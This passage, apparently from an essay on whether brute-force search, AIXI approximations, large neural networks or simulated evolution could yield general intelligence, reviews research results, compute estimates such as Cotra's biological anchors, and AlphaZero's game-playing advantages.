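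The earlier task helped because the new program began by raising the probability of the instructions in the old solution. Under OOPS's initial settings, the essential part of the Hanoi program had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, equivalent to a program of about 44 bits. With the earlier solution, the whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 33 bits. Schmidhuber estimated that this made the search about 1,000 times faster, reducing it from years to days.

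But OOPS also had a lot of human help. Schmidhuber chose the training task, supplied instructions for moving a disk and swapping pegs, and made the most relevant instructions more likely from the start. He calculated that if he had kept only the seven necessary instructions, OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without any training. The experiment shows that experience can greatly shorten a search through programs, but OOPS can't invent a useful series of easier tasks by itself.

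### Later approximations of AIXI

Researchers have since improved MC-AIXI-CTW mainly by giving it better models. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) modified CTW to average over a strictly larger class of models, while the computation required grows at the same rate. The new method consistently compressed a standard set of test files better than CTW did, but it was still designed for sequences in which only a fixed number of recent bits matter.

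Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) removed this restriction in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, bases its trees on yes-or-no questions about the entire history instead of on the most recent bits. One such question is whether the infection rate in some group is above a certain level. The agent selects useful questions from a large set people have prepared, and plans with the same kind of tree search as before.

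The hardest test was controlling a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. At each step, the agent could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the people or quarantine some proportion. The researchers prepared 1,489 questions to give the agent information about the epidemic. When vaccines were weak, the agent quarantined people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly, which may have been the best strategy. When vaccines were stronger, it vaccinated at nearly every step, even though doses after the second had no further effect, which the questions did not give it enough information to discover.

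The agent's success depended on how the questions were chosen. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues chose them with a standard statistical method, the agent did not improve with experience. Two older learning methods also failed to improve on the epidemic problem, although they could use the same questions.

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) describes Φ-AIXI-CTW as the best approximation of AIXI to date and extends the agent so that its set of questions can change after the start.

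Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, changed how the agent plans. Their agent, AIQI, directly predicts the total reward that will follow each possible action, rather than simulating the future, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. They proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes as close as desired to the best possible behaviour, provided that its hypotheses include the correct one. This result is mainly theoretical and gives no upper limit on how much computation or experience AIQI needs.

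### Would a planet's worth of computers help?

MC-AIXI-CTW's code is public, and people arguing online about the prospects for AGI have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some see it as a working but very inefficient general intelligence, which would become superhuman with a planet's worth of computing power. They think AIXI turned the vague problem of intelligence into the precise problem of predicting sequences, where researchers can measure their progress. They see the remaining work as engineering, though it might take decades.

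Their opponents reply that any program that tries everything is "inefficient but working" in this sense. A program that tested every possible molecule would eventually find a cure for any disease that a drug can cure, but writing it would bring medicine no closer to a cure. They add that a predictor good enough to make AIXI work would have to learn from books and apply theorems, so it would already need to be highly intelligent. In their view, reducing intelligence to prediction therefore leaves the hard part unsolved.

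One programmer who had implemented the agent suspected that even a planet's worth of computers would not be enough, and identified two faults. The predictor gives priority to the most recent bits, so it has difficulty connecting events separated by a lot of noise. The search has to try every action at least once, which is impractical when there are very many actions. The programmer considered both faults technical and thought someone might fix them.

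More computing power would barely improve the predictor. Suppose the agent sees a signal bit, then 19 random bits, and then has to predict a copy of the signal. A suffix tree reads the history backwards, so it must branch on all 19 random bits before it reaches the signal. Those bits can form about 524,000 patterns, and the tree has to learn the prediction separately for each one. With 38 random bits, there would be about 275 billion. A faster computer would make exactly the same predictions from the same history, because CTW already calculates its average exactly. It could run a simulated environment faster to collect more experience, but each additional random bit would double the experience needed. A tree that could branch directly on the signal would need only two cases. Veness and colleagues proposed trees of this kind in 2010, and Φ-AIXI-CTW uses them.

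More computing power does help the search. A robot arm with ten joints and ten settings for each joint has 10 billion possible actions. At 1,000 simulations a second, roughly the agent's speed in the cheese maze, trying each action once would take about four months. The world's AI chips are very roughly a trillion times faster than the 2010 workstation, so they could try every action in a fraction of a second. But each additional joint multiplies the number of actions by ten, so 12 more joints would cancel the speedup. Choosing the settings one joint at a time would let the search discard bad combinations early. AIQI in its current form would have the same problem, because it also evaluates every action.

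A planet's worth of computers would not make MC-AIXI-CTW superhuman. With unlimited computing power and a memory of 96 bits, it would plan perfectly over its chosen horizon, but with a very poor model of the world. A search through all possible programs doesn't have this limitation, but it soon runs into physical limits. Schmidhuber estimated in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that a computer with the mass of the Sun, running at the limits of physics, might find an additional 200-bit program in a minute. An additional 300-bit program would remain out of reach for centuries.

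The sceptics are right that we can learn little from such a search about how close AGI is, but MC-AIXI-CTW is not a brute-force program. CTW averages over an astronomical number of models in about a hundred steps per bit, so a very large class of hypotheses doesn't always require a lot of computation. The same learning and planning methods also worked on nine quite different problems. This is evidence that AIXI can guide the design of learning programs, although nobody has found a similar shortcut for the class of all programs.

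The later work suggests that the remaining problems are technical but substantial. Yang-Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on a single 12-core desktop computer, so choosing better models helped them more than a large increase in computing power would have. However, they wrote in 2022 that it was still an open question whether anyone could build a good practical approximation of AIXI. People had to prepare the questions their agent could use, and a fully general learner would have to generate them itself.

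## Do large neural networks do AIXI's job at a payable cost?

Unlike Φ-AIXI-CTW, a neural network learns during training which features of its input are useful. Some researchers who developed the theory of AIXI, including Hutter, argue that a large network trained to predict varied data also approximates Solomonoff induction. Such a network is practical to run because most of the computation happens during training. The argument holds for an ideal network, but a real one can come very close to the ideal on average and still do extremely badly on rare problems.

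### Learning to imitate Bayes' rule

Developers train language models to minimise log loss. The model assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the symbol that came next. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and three bits if it was 1/8.

Suppose the training data are unlabeled sequences of coin tosses, half from fair coins and half from coins that land heads 90% of the time. Of the sequences that begin with two heads, 81% continue with a third. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency, so a perfectly trained network predicts 0.81 after two heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Two heads raise the probability of the biased coin from 0.5 to 0.764, and 0.764 × 0.9 + 0.236 × 0.5 is 0.81.

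The network arrives at this number without a list of coins or any instruction to use Bayes' rule. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, call this amortised Bayesian prediction. The compute-heavy comparison of hypotheses happens once, during training. The weights then stay fixed, and the network adapts to each new sequence by reading it. A network with 70 billion parameters uses roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, while the learner that tried every 40-bit program needed about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps to predict one digit.

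Genewein and colleagues review several experiments in which the exact Bayesian answer is known. Networks trained on coin tosses matched it, and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails. In a harder test, the coin's bias changed at unknown times. Over 256 tosses, the trained networks' total loss differed from the exact algorithm's by only about a hundredth of a bit.

### Training on random programs

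If the training sequences are the outputs of random programs, the ideal network is Solomonoff's predictor. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, but it is easy to sample from it by feeding coin flips to a universal machine and recording the output.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried a limited version of this. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each program for at most 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. Most random programs produce dull output, so they also found a way to choose instructions that produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that a prior adjusted this way can remain universal, provided every program keeps some chance of appearing.

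Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better, and all networks were worse at predicting the outputs of longer programs. Nobody can calculate the ideal score, so the researchers compared the networks with a rather loose bound, based on a shortened version of the program behind each sequence, and every network beat it. Transformers, the type of network used in most language models, also became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, that were not in their training data.

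Another experiment used data from prediction suffix trees, the models inside MC-AIXI-CTW. CTW is the best possible predictor for such data. The largest transformer matched it, as did the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time. Both networks learned to do this through ordinary training, without anyone programming the method.

The match did not hold on longer sequences. In tests on 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the LSTMs got gradually worse and the transformers failed badly, whereas CTW works at any length. Genewein and colleagues think the transformers failed because they had not been trained on the codes that mark later positions.

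Training on samples doesn't remove the exponential term either. In 64 million random draws, a program with a probability of 2⁻²⁰ appears about 60 times, but one with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ has less than one chance in ten million of appearing. The network may still predict the second program's output well if it resembles the output of more common programs, but this isn't guaranteed.

### Small average errors and large rare ones

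Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much less accurate an imperfect network can be than the ideal predictor. Let η be the network's excess log loss over the ideal predictor's, in bits, for a whole sequence. Averaged over all environments, weighted by their priors, the network's total squared error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most 0.69 × η. In a single environment with prior weight w, the excess can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor. Under Solomonoff's prior, this is about η × 2^K, where K is the length of the shortest program for the environment. Li and Teng proved that an excess this large can occur in infinitely many environments.

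Their construction uses a rare opening, such as a string of binary digits that has one chance in a billion of starting a sequence. After this string, a network guesses at random for the next million digits, and everywhere else it predicts as well as the ideal predictor. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the average loss rises by at most 10⁶ × 10⁻⁹, or 0.001 bits, which a developer would hardly notice. But in an environment that always produces this opening, the network gets about half a million digits wrong, while the ideal predictor makes at most 30 mistakes if the environment's prior weight is also about one in a billion.

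The exponential term is now in the accuracy requirement instead of the computing time. For each bit added to K, the network's excess loss must fall by half to keep the same worst-case guarantee.

The choice of universal machine hardly matters for exact prediction, but it matters more for an approximate predictor. Changing the machine can multiply the η term in Li and Teng's bound by as much as 4^c, where c is an upper bound, in bits, on how much the change alters the length of any program. If c is 20, this factor is about a trillion.

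Developers can avoid much of the problem by choosing the training data. Li and Teng show that if a family of tasks makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the η-dependent part of the average error on those tasks grows only as η/λ, however rare the tasks were originally. Giving such a family 1% of the data replaces a factor of a billion with a factor of 100. This guarantees good predictions only for the families developers thought to include, so it is a weaker kind of generality than Solomonoff's.

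### What a network trained on text can do elsewhere

Language models learn from human writing instead of random programs. One test of their generality is whether they can compress other kinds of data, since giving likely symbols shorter codes turns any good predictor into a good compressor.

Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on text, compressed images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the PNG format, and recorded speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. All methods had to work on pieces of 2,048 bytes, which probably gave Chinchilla an advantage over the ordinary compressors. A text-trained transformer with 3.2 million parameters compressed text well but more than doubled the size of the images.

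In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that small models trained on several types of data could learn to compress those types well, but that the skill generally transferred poorly to types they hadn't seen. According to Genewein and colleagues, the ability to transfer must appear between 20 million and about a billion parameters. They consider it an open question whether large models can transfer because their training data are so broad or because of how the networks are built.

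Using a general model like Chinchilla for compression also requires storing the model itself, which takes up about 140 gigabytes. It saves 0.137 gigabytes per gigabyte of images compared with PNG, so it would begin to save space overall only after about 1,000 gigabytes.

### Moving the planning into training

AIXI's exhaustive planning would be infeasible even if its predictor needed little computation. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed an alternative called Self-AIXI, which Genewein and colleagues describe. Self-AIXI has hypotheses about its own behaviour as well as its environment. For each possible next action, it estimates the total reward if it then behaves as it predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. This action is at least as good as the one it expected to take. It then updates its predictions of its own behaviour on the action it took, so they gradually incorporate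 the improvements.

An agent with four possible actions therefore compares only four options in each cycle, however far ahead it looks. Catt and colleagues proved that the expected value of Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to that of AIXI's in the limit of unlimited experience. Self-AIXI still needs a mixture over all computable environments, so it reduces the computation needed for planning but not for prediction. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI, which predicts total reward directly, takes a similar approach, and Meulemans and colleagues built on Self-AIXI to design agents that are part of the world they predict.

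Another experiment in the review provides practical evidence from chess. Researchers labelled the positions in 10 million games with evaluations from Stockfish 16, a very strong chess program that searches many moves ahead, and trained transformers to predict these evaluations. The transformers then played without any search, and almost all the positions in these new games were not in the training data. The table compares the largest transformer with other programs. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero combine a neural network with search, and the researchers also tested their networks without it.

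| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating (Elo) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

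Training gave the transformer much of the benefit of Stockfish's search, but not all of it. Stockfish was rated 412 Elo points higher, so it would be expected to score about 91% against the transformer. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero each gained more than 400 points when search was added to their value networks. The transformer's training labels came from a program that searches, so the experiment shows that a network can store the results of a search, which is easier than doing without search altogether.

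An agent that plans with a learned model has a further problem, because its actions determine which predictions it needs. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, points out that a planner tends to choose actions for which the model is too optimistic. If the agent encounters a situation κ times as often as it occurs in the training data, the worst-case excess error is on the order of κ × η × 2^K. The factors κ and 2^K multiply only if the agent's observations have already revealed that it is in the rare environment.

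Suwandi's bound on the resulting planning error is less alarming. Suppose that total reward lies between 0 and 1, the model's excess loss is 10⁻⁵ bits, and a plan mostly leads to situations at most 1,000 times as common under the plan as in training. The model's estimate of the plan's value then differs from the ideal predictor's by at most 0.06, plus the probability that the plan leads to a situation that exceeds the 1,000-fold limit.

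Recordings of other agents are a poor substitute for a model's own experience. For example, people in videos of themselves opening their own safes nearly always enter the right code. If a model trained on these videos enters a random code, it may treat its own choice as evidence that the code is right. Genewein and colleagues call such mistakes causal delusions and think that avoiding them requires training in which the model acts and sees the results.

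### Learning as saved search time

Solomonoff observed in the 1980s that experience can reduce the exponential slowdown of Levin search by letting a searcher reuse parts of earlier solutions. OOPS did this on the Towers of Hanoi. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) works out in general how much time experience can save, though it considers only tasks with a verifier, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right.

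A language model that reasons step by step can be treated as a search through possible chains of reasoning. If a solution takes T steps and the model would produce it with probability p, a well-organised search finds it in about T/p steps. For a 100-step solution with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, this is about 10¹⁴ steps. If training raises the probability to 2⁻¹⁰, the search takes about 100,000 steps, which makes it about a billion times faster.

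In this example, training provided 30 bits of information about the solution. Achille and Soatto prove that, for an ideal learner, the base-2 logarithm of the speedup equals the number of bits by which the training data shorten the description of the solution, so each useful bit halves the search time. Hints in a prompt work the same way, so ten relevant bits make the search about 1,000 times faster.

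If past and future tasks come independently from the same source, past examples help only by providing information about that source, so they cannot save more bits than the shortest program describing it contains. A simple source therefore allows only a limited speedup, however many examples the learner sees. Solomonoff's prior is a simple source, since a few lines can define it, and a universal searcher can learn almost nothing from samples of it. This does not contradict the results of Grau-Moya and colleagues, because their networks started without a universal prior and had to learn it.

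Learning is therefore most useful in a complicated world where the same facts keep recurring, and human writing seems to describe such a world. Hilberg's law is an empirical regularity in which the information shared by two consecutive stretches of text grows with their length n, roughly as n^0.8. One possible reason is that texts refer to an endless supply of lasting facts, some very often (the colour of the sky) and others very rarely (somebody's house number). If the law also holds for chains of reasoning, a solution ten times as long can gain about six times as many bits from training. Achille and Soatto's prediction that hard problems benefit most depends on the assumption that it does.

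Achille and Soatto also show that a solver with a verifier and unlimited time doesn't need to learn anything, because it can try every answer. Suppose a blind search for a solution takes 2⁶⁰ steps. A solver limited to 2²⁰ steps has to learn 40 bits about the solution, but one allowed 2⁵⁰ steps needs only 10. They therefore warn that as developers give models more computation, the models could become "savants" that get good results by brute force and learn little they can use elsewhere. They recommend that the reward penalize the time a model takes.

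This warning comes from theory rather than from measurements of real models, and it assumes that the solver has a verifier to check its answers. A solver forecasting next month's weather can list every possible forecast but can't tell which one is right, so it has to learn from data even if its computing time is unlimited.

### Is everything an approximation of AIXI?

AIXI is by definition the best possible agent, so any work on AGI could be called an attempt to approximate it. One sceptic in the online debate about AIXI agreed, but only "in a rather useless sense", as a hot-air balloon is an attempt to reach the Moon. The sceptic expected any real progress to come from new ideas that brute-force search had not discovered. Defenders replied that some problems need exponential time, so any universal solver will sometimes need it too. They added that an approximation only has to work on enough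 ordinary cases, as freight-scheduling software does, and that a theory as strange as AIXI could easily inspire new ideas.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues give a more specific defence. They describe training on internet text as universal compression with limited resources, and note that the predictor could in principle take over most of AIXI's work. They think this partly supports the idea that present methods can go quite far, but say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. Like the sceptic, they credit past progress to better priors, heuristics, simplified models and learned estimates of value rather than to brute force.

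We think the connection is more useful than the sceptic allowed. It implies that training on log loss alone should produce a predictor as good as CTW, and experiments confirmed this. It also explains why adding rare tasks to the training data should help. But real models fall short of the ideal it describes. Genewein and colleagues cite a study in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that any Bayesian predictor must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information.

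The connection does not show that full generality is computationally feasible. The theory of amortised prediction does not remove the factor of 2^K for an arbitrary environment, and a network can have an excellent average loss even if it predicts rare environments badly. The success of large networks suggests instead that real-world data are easier to learn from than the worst case. Although these data are complex, the same facts and methods recur so often that a network can learn them once and use them on many tasks.

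An early AGI built this way could therefore need little compute for work that resembles what people have already written down, and far more for problems whose solutions share little with its training data. It would have to search for whatever information the data did not provide, and each missing bit would double the expected search time.

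## Could blind search or simulated evolution find general intelligence?

Evolution is the only known search that has produced general intelligence without an intelligent designer. It used no training data or theory of learning, so a large enough computer might in principle repeat it. The best-known estimate of the computation involved is 10⁴¹ FLOP, about 200 trillion times the training compute of Grok 4.

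Evolution needed far fewer trials than the learner that tries every program, because natural selection keeps partial successes. A mutation that slightly improves a nervous system can spread, and later mutations then start from the improved version. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. An exhaustive search with even 10⁴⁰ trials would cover only strings of up to about 130 bits, while the human genome contains about 6 billion bits (750 megabytes).

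### Adding up the work of every brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the 10⁴¹ estimate for the foundation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train it, and one of her reference points was the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. It is the product of three numbers:

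- about 10²¹ animals alive at any time
- about 10⁴ FLOP/s for each animal
- about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution

The first two numbers are for nematodes, tiny worms with only a few thousand connections between their nerve cells. Larger brains hardly affect the total. By Cotra's figures, today's human population contributes about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and humans did not exist for nearly all of evolution.

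A tenfold error in any of the three numbers changes the total tenfold. The time is the least uncertain. The first nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so rounding to 10¹⁶ nearly halves the total. The number of nematodes could be ten times higher or lower.

The computation per animal is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour a simulation has to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the number of neurons instead of the number of worms. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a realistic model of its electrical activity takes 1.2 million. The table applies these figures to a billion years of evolution.

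| Assumptions | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Cotra's central estimate | 10⁴¹ |
| The same, with 10²⁰ or 10²² nematodes | 10⁴⁰ or 10⁴² |
| 10²⁵ neurons, modelled in groups at 1 FLOP/s per neuron | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 10²⁵ neurons, simple model | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 10²⁵ neurons, realistic electrical model | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 10²⁵ neurons, most detailed model | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The low end of Shulman and Bostrom's published range is a thousand times lower than the third row, but the inputs they list do not support so low a figure.

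### The missing environment

A simulation of evolution would have to compute the weather, food and predators that the real world provided to animals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several attempts to account for this extra computation. Running a world like Minecraft's takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and one model of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a computer capable of 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Over a billion years, either would add at most about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is negligible next to 10⁴¹.

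But this assumes that all the animals share one fairly crude world. If each of the 10²¹ worms needed a Minecraft world of its own, the environment would take 50 million times as much computation as the brains, bringing the total to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. One blogger proposed simulating every atom and arrived at 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think even that is probably too low, because it allows only one operation per atom per second.

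The forecaster Ege Erdil started instead from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. After allowing for how inefficiently nature uses this energy to process information, he estimated that evolution performed the equivalent of 10⁴⁵ FLOP in a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced his assumptions about efficiency with figures for the human body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. This method may give an upper bound on how much computing nature did, but simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself.

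Engineers could also leave out much of what evolution did. Much of natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites, and lethal mutations keep recurring. Selection often works against intelligence because larger brains need more food and take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. They write that the savings in computation could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures.

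### Would evolution succeed a second time?

Even a perfect simulation of the Earth might not produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, it takes extraordinary luck and evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Because of an observation selection effect, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved in either case. If intelligence is extremely rare, 10⁴¹ FLOP is the computation needed for one attempt that happened to succeed, and finding intelligence again could take far more.

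Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose you know that a coin toss determines how many people exist, ten for heads and a thousand for tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for possibilities with more observers, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads.

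The self-indication assumption all but rules out the possibility that intelligence rarely evolves, because a universe in which it evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us. However, the same reasoning makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we give that idea any initial probability above zero. Someone who finds this unacceptable can adopt the self-sampling assumption, under which the mere fact that we evolved is no evidence either way, so we have to use other biological facts to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

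Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is one such fact. The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any step happened elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses still developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Without training, one captive crow bent a wire into a hook to retrieve food. Getting from a primitive nervous system to this level therefore probably did not require extreme luck.

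This evidence is limited because all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, whose nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on. No lineage but ours has reached human-level intelligence, though the first species to do so may prevent others from following. Crow and octopus brains might also work in ways that don't scale up.

The timing of evolution is also evidence of how many unlikely steps intelligence required. A step is "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet is habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ, so among planets that complete all n steps in time, a fraction 0.8ⁿ do so in the first 80% of the habitable period. The Earth is about 80% of the way through its own period, with perhaps 1.1 billion of 5.5 billion years left. With 7 hard steps, 21% of successful planets would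 have finished as early as ours did. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 steps about one in 5 billion. We can therefore rule out a history that needed hundreds of hard steps. The same model implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

The timing of evolutionary steps does not show how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's example of a person who has one hour to open several locks by trial and error. Among the rare people who succeed, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years both open after about the same time. If a single step after the first neurons had one chance in a million, repeating evolution would take about a million attempts and 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that correcting for luck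 would multiply the computation needed by at most about a million. He also argued that no correction would be needed if all the relevant abilities arose in the last 10 million years, since hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart.

The physicist Brandon Carter was more pessimistic, and concluded from the timing that most Earth-like planets never produce intelligence. Intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, a large part of the planet's habitable period. Biology gives no reason why the typical time should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier, so Carter inferred that it is probably much longer. But the improbable steps may have come before the first neurons, for instance at the origin of life, and an AI developer would not have to repeat those.

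### Biological anchors and Yudkowsky's objection

The evolution estimate is one of six that Cotra called biological anchors. Each uses a quantity from biology to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. The three neural-network anchors assume a model somewhat larger than the human brain and differ in how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
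|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Biological Anchors* that combining the anchors with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052.

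Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach of estimating AGI's compute needs from biology. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. That comparison fails because brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about it. The compute needed for AGI depends on how much people know about building minds, which can't be inferred from biology.

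He added that the evolution figure was bound to be too high, because only someone with no idea how to design a mind would repeat evolution, and such knowledge usually grows. He had said the same of a similar estimate of about 10⁴³ operations, which he recalls from around 2006. He said so before anyone could be sure which better method would replace repeating evolution.

Cotra had already limited her claim, which answers part of this. In a passage that Ahuja and Schmidt quote, she claims only that researchers could probably train a transformative model with 2020 methods and some amount of compute between a human lifetime's and evolution's, not that anyone has to build it that way. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date of transformative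 AI. He also objected, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that Yudkowsky made the framework sound as if it assumed that modern machine learning would lead to transformative AI.

Events since then have partly supported both sides. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective, attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithms, which improved about threefold a year rather than the roughly 30% Cotra had expected. This fits Yudkowsky's objection that knowledge was the factor nobody could graph. But algorithms improved through steady gains in efficiency, and the new paradigm he expected has not appeared. With corrected growth rates, a later version of the same model predicts AGI in about 2030.

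We think the objection rules out using 10⁴¹ FLOP as a best guess. It is a much weaker objection to using the figure as an upper bound, which requires only that engineers can do at least as well as natural selection. The more serious problem for the bound is that evolution may have been lucky, or that simulating its environment may take a great deal of computation.

### How far away is 10⁴¹ FLOP?

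All the world's AI chips, at the upper estimate for mid-2026, would need about 35 billion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations. If the largest known training run kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in 2025, it would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years. It would take 26 years at 3.6-fold a year, the rate in Alexander's retrospective, and 34 years at 2.6-fold, the recent growth rate of the world's total AI computing speed.

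Energy would stop this growth much sooner unless chips became far more efficient. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The world generates roughly 10²⁰ joules of electricity a year, enough for about 2 × 10³² FLOP if AI training used all of it. Fivefold growth would reach that limit in about 8 years. Even all the solar energy the Earth absorbs, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, would allow only 8 × 10³⁶ FLOP a year, so simulating evolution on such chips would use more than 12,000 years of that energy.

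The laws of physics would allow more computation for the same energy. If each operation erased between 100 and 1,000 bits, as Erdil assumed, the minimum energy for 10⁴¹ FLOP under Landauer's principle would be about 1% to 7% of a year's solar energy. Chips would have to become between 100,000 and a million times more efficient to reach that minimum.

Nobody is likely to need such a computer. On Cotra's figures, Grok 4's entire training used about as much computation as 50 seconds of evolution. She made the same comparison for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, and its training came to a small fraction of a second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, both systems should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons. They can do much more than that, so 10⁴¹ FLOP is at best a very loose upper bound on the computation needed to train AGI.

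Part of the difference is that language models learn from human writing, which contains some of the results of evolution and thousands of years of culture. A search that began with random networks in an empty world would lack this advantage and might need far more compute than current models do.

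## Why does mastering games not carry over to hard science?

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind described in 2018, began with a random network and no examples of human play. Within four hours of training it overtook the chess program Stockfish, and the same method mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. These results don't show that the method could discover drugs or laws of physics if given enough computers, because board games have several properties that suit an inefficient learner, and most of science lacks at least one of them.

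### What AlphaZero could rely on

AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it ran 800 simulations guided by its network and picked a move they favoured. The network then trained on the results, so it guided the simulations better in later games.

Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. A person who played one game an hour without a break would need 5,000 years to play as many. About 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips generated the games. At their rated speed, they could perform at most 1.5 × 10²² operations in nine hours, about 1/30,000 of Grok 4's training compute.

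Four properties of chess made this possible:

- **An exact and cheap simulator.** The rules determine the position after every move, and a computer can work it out almost instantly. AlphaZero's simulated games were therefore as informative as real ones.
- **Short rules.** A few pages of code cover every legal move, and nothing outside the board affects the game.
- **A clear score.** Every game ended in a win, a draw or a loss, so nobody had to judge how well the program had played.
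- **Unlimited retries.** A lost game cost only electricity, and the next one started from the same position.

Self-play also provided a series of tasks of rising difficulty, which OOPS lacked. AlphaZero's first opponent was as weak as AlphaZero itself, and the two improved together.

The simulator matters less than it once did. MC-AIXI-CTW had to learn the rules of Pac-Man from experience and never learned to chase ghosts. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, planned with a model it had learned and matched AlphaZero at chess. But it still trained on millions of games whose outcomes followed exact rules.

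### Learning a new game quickly

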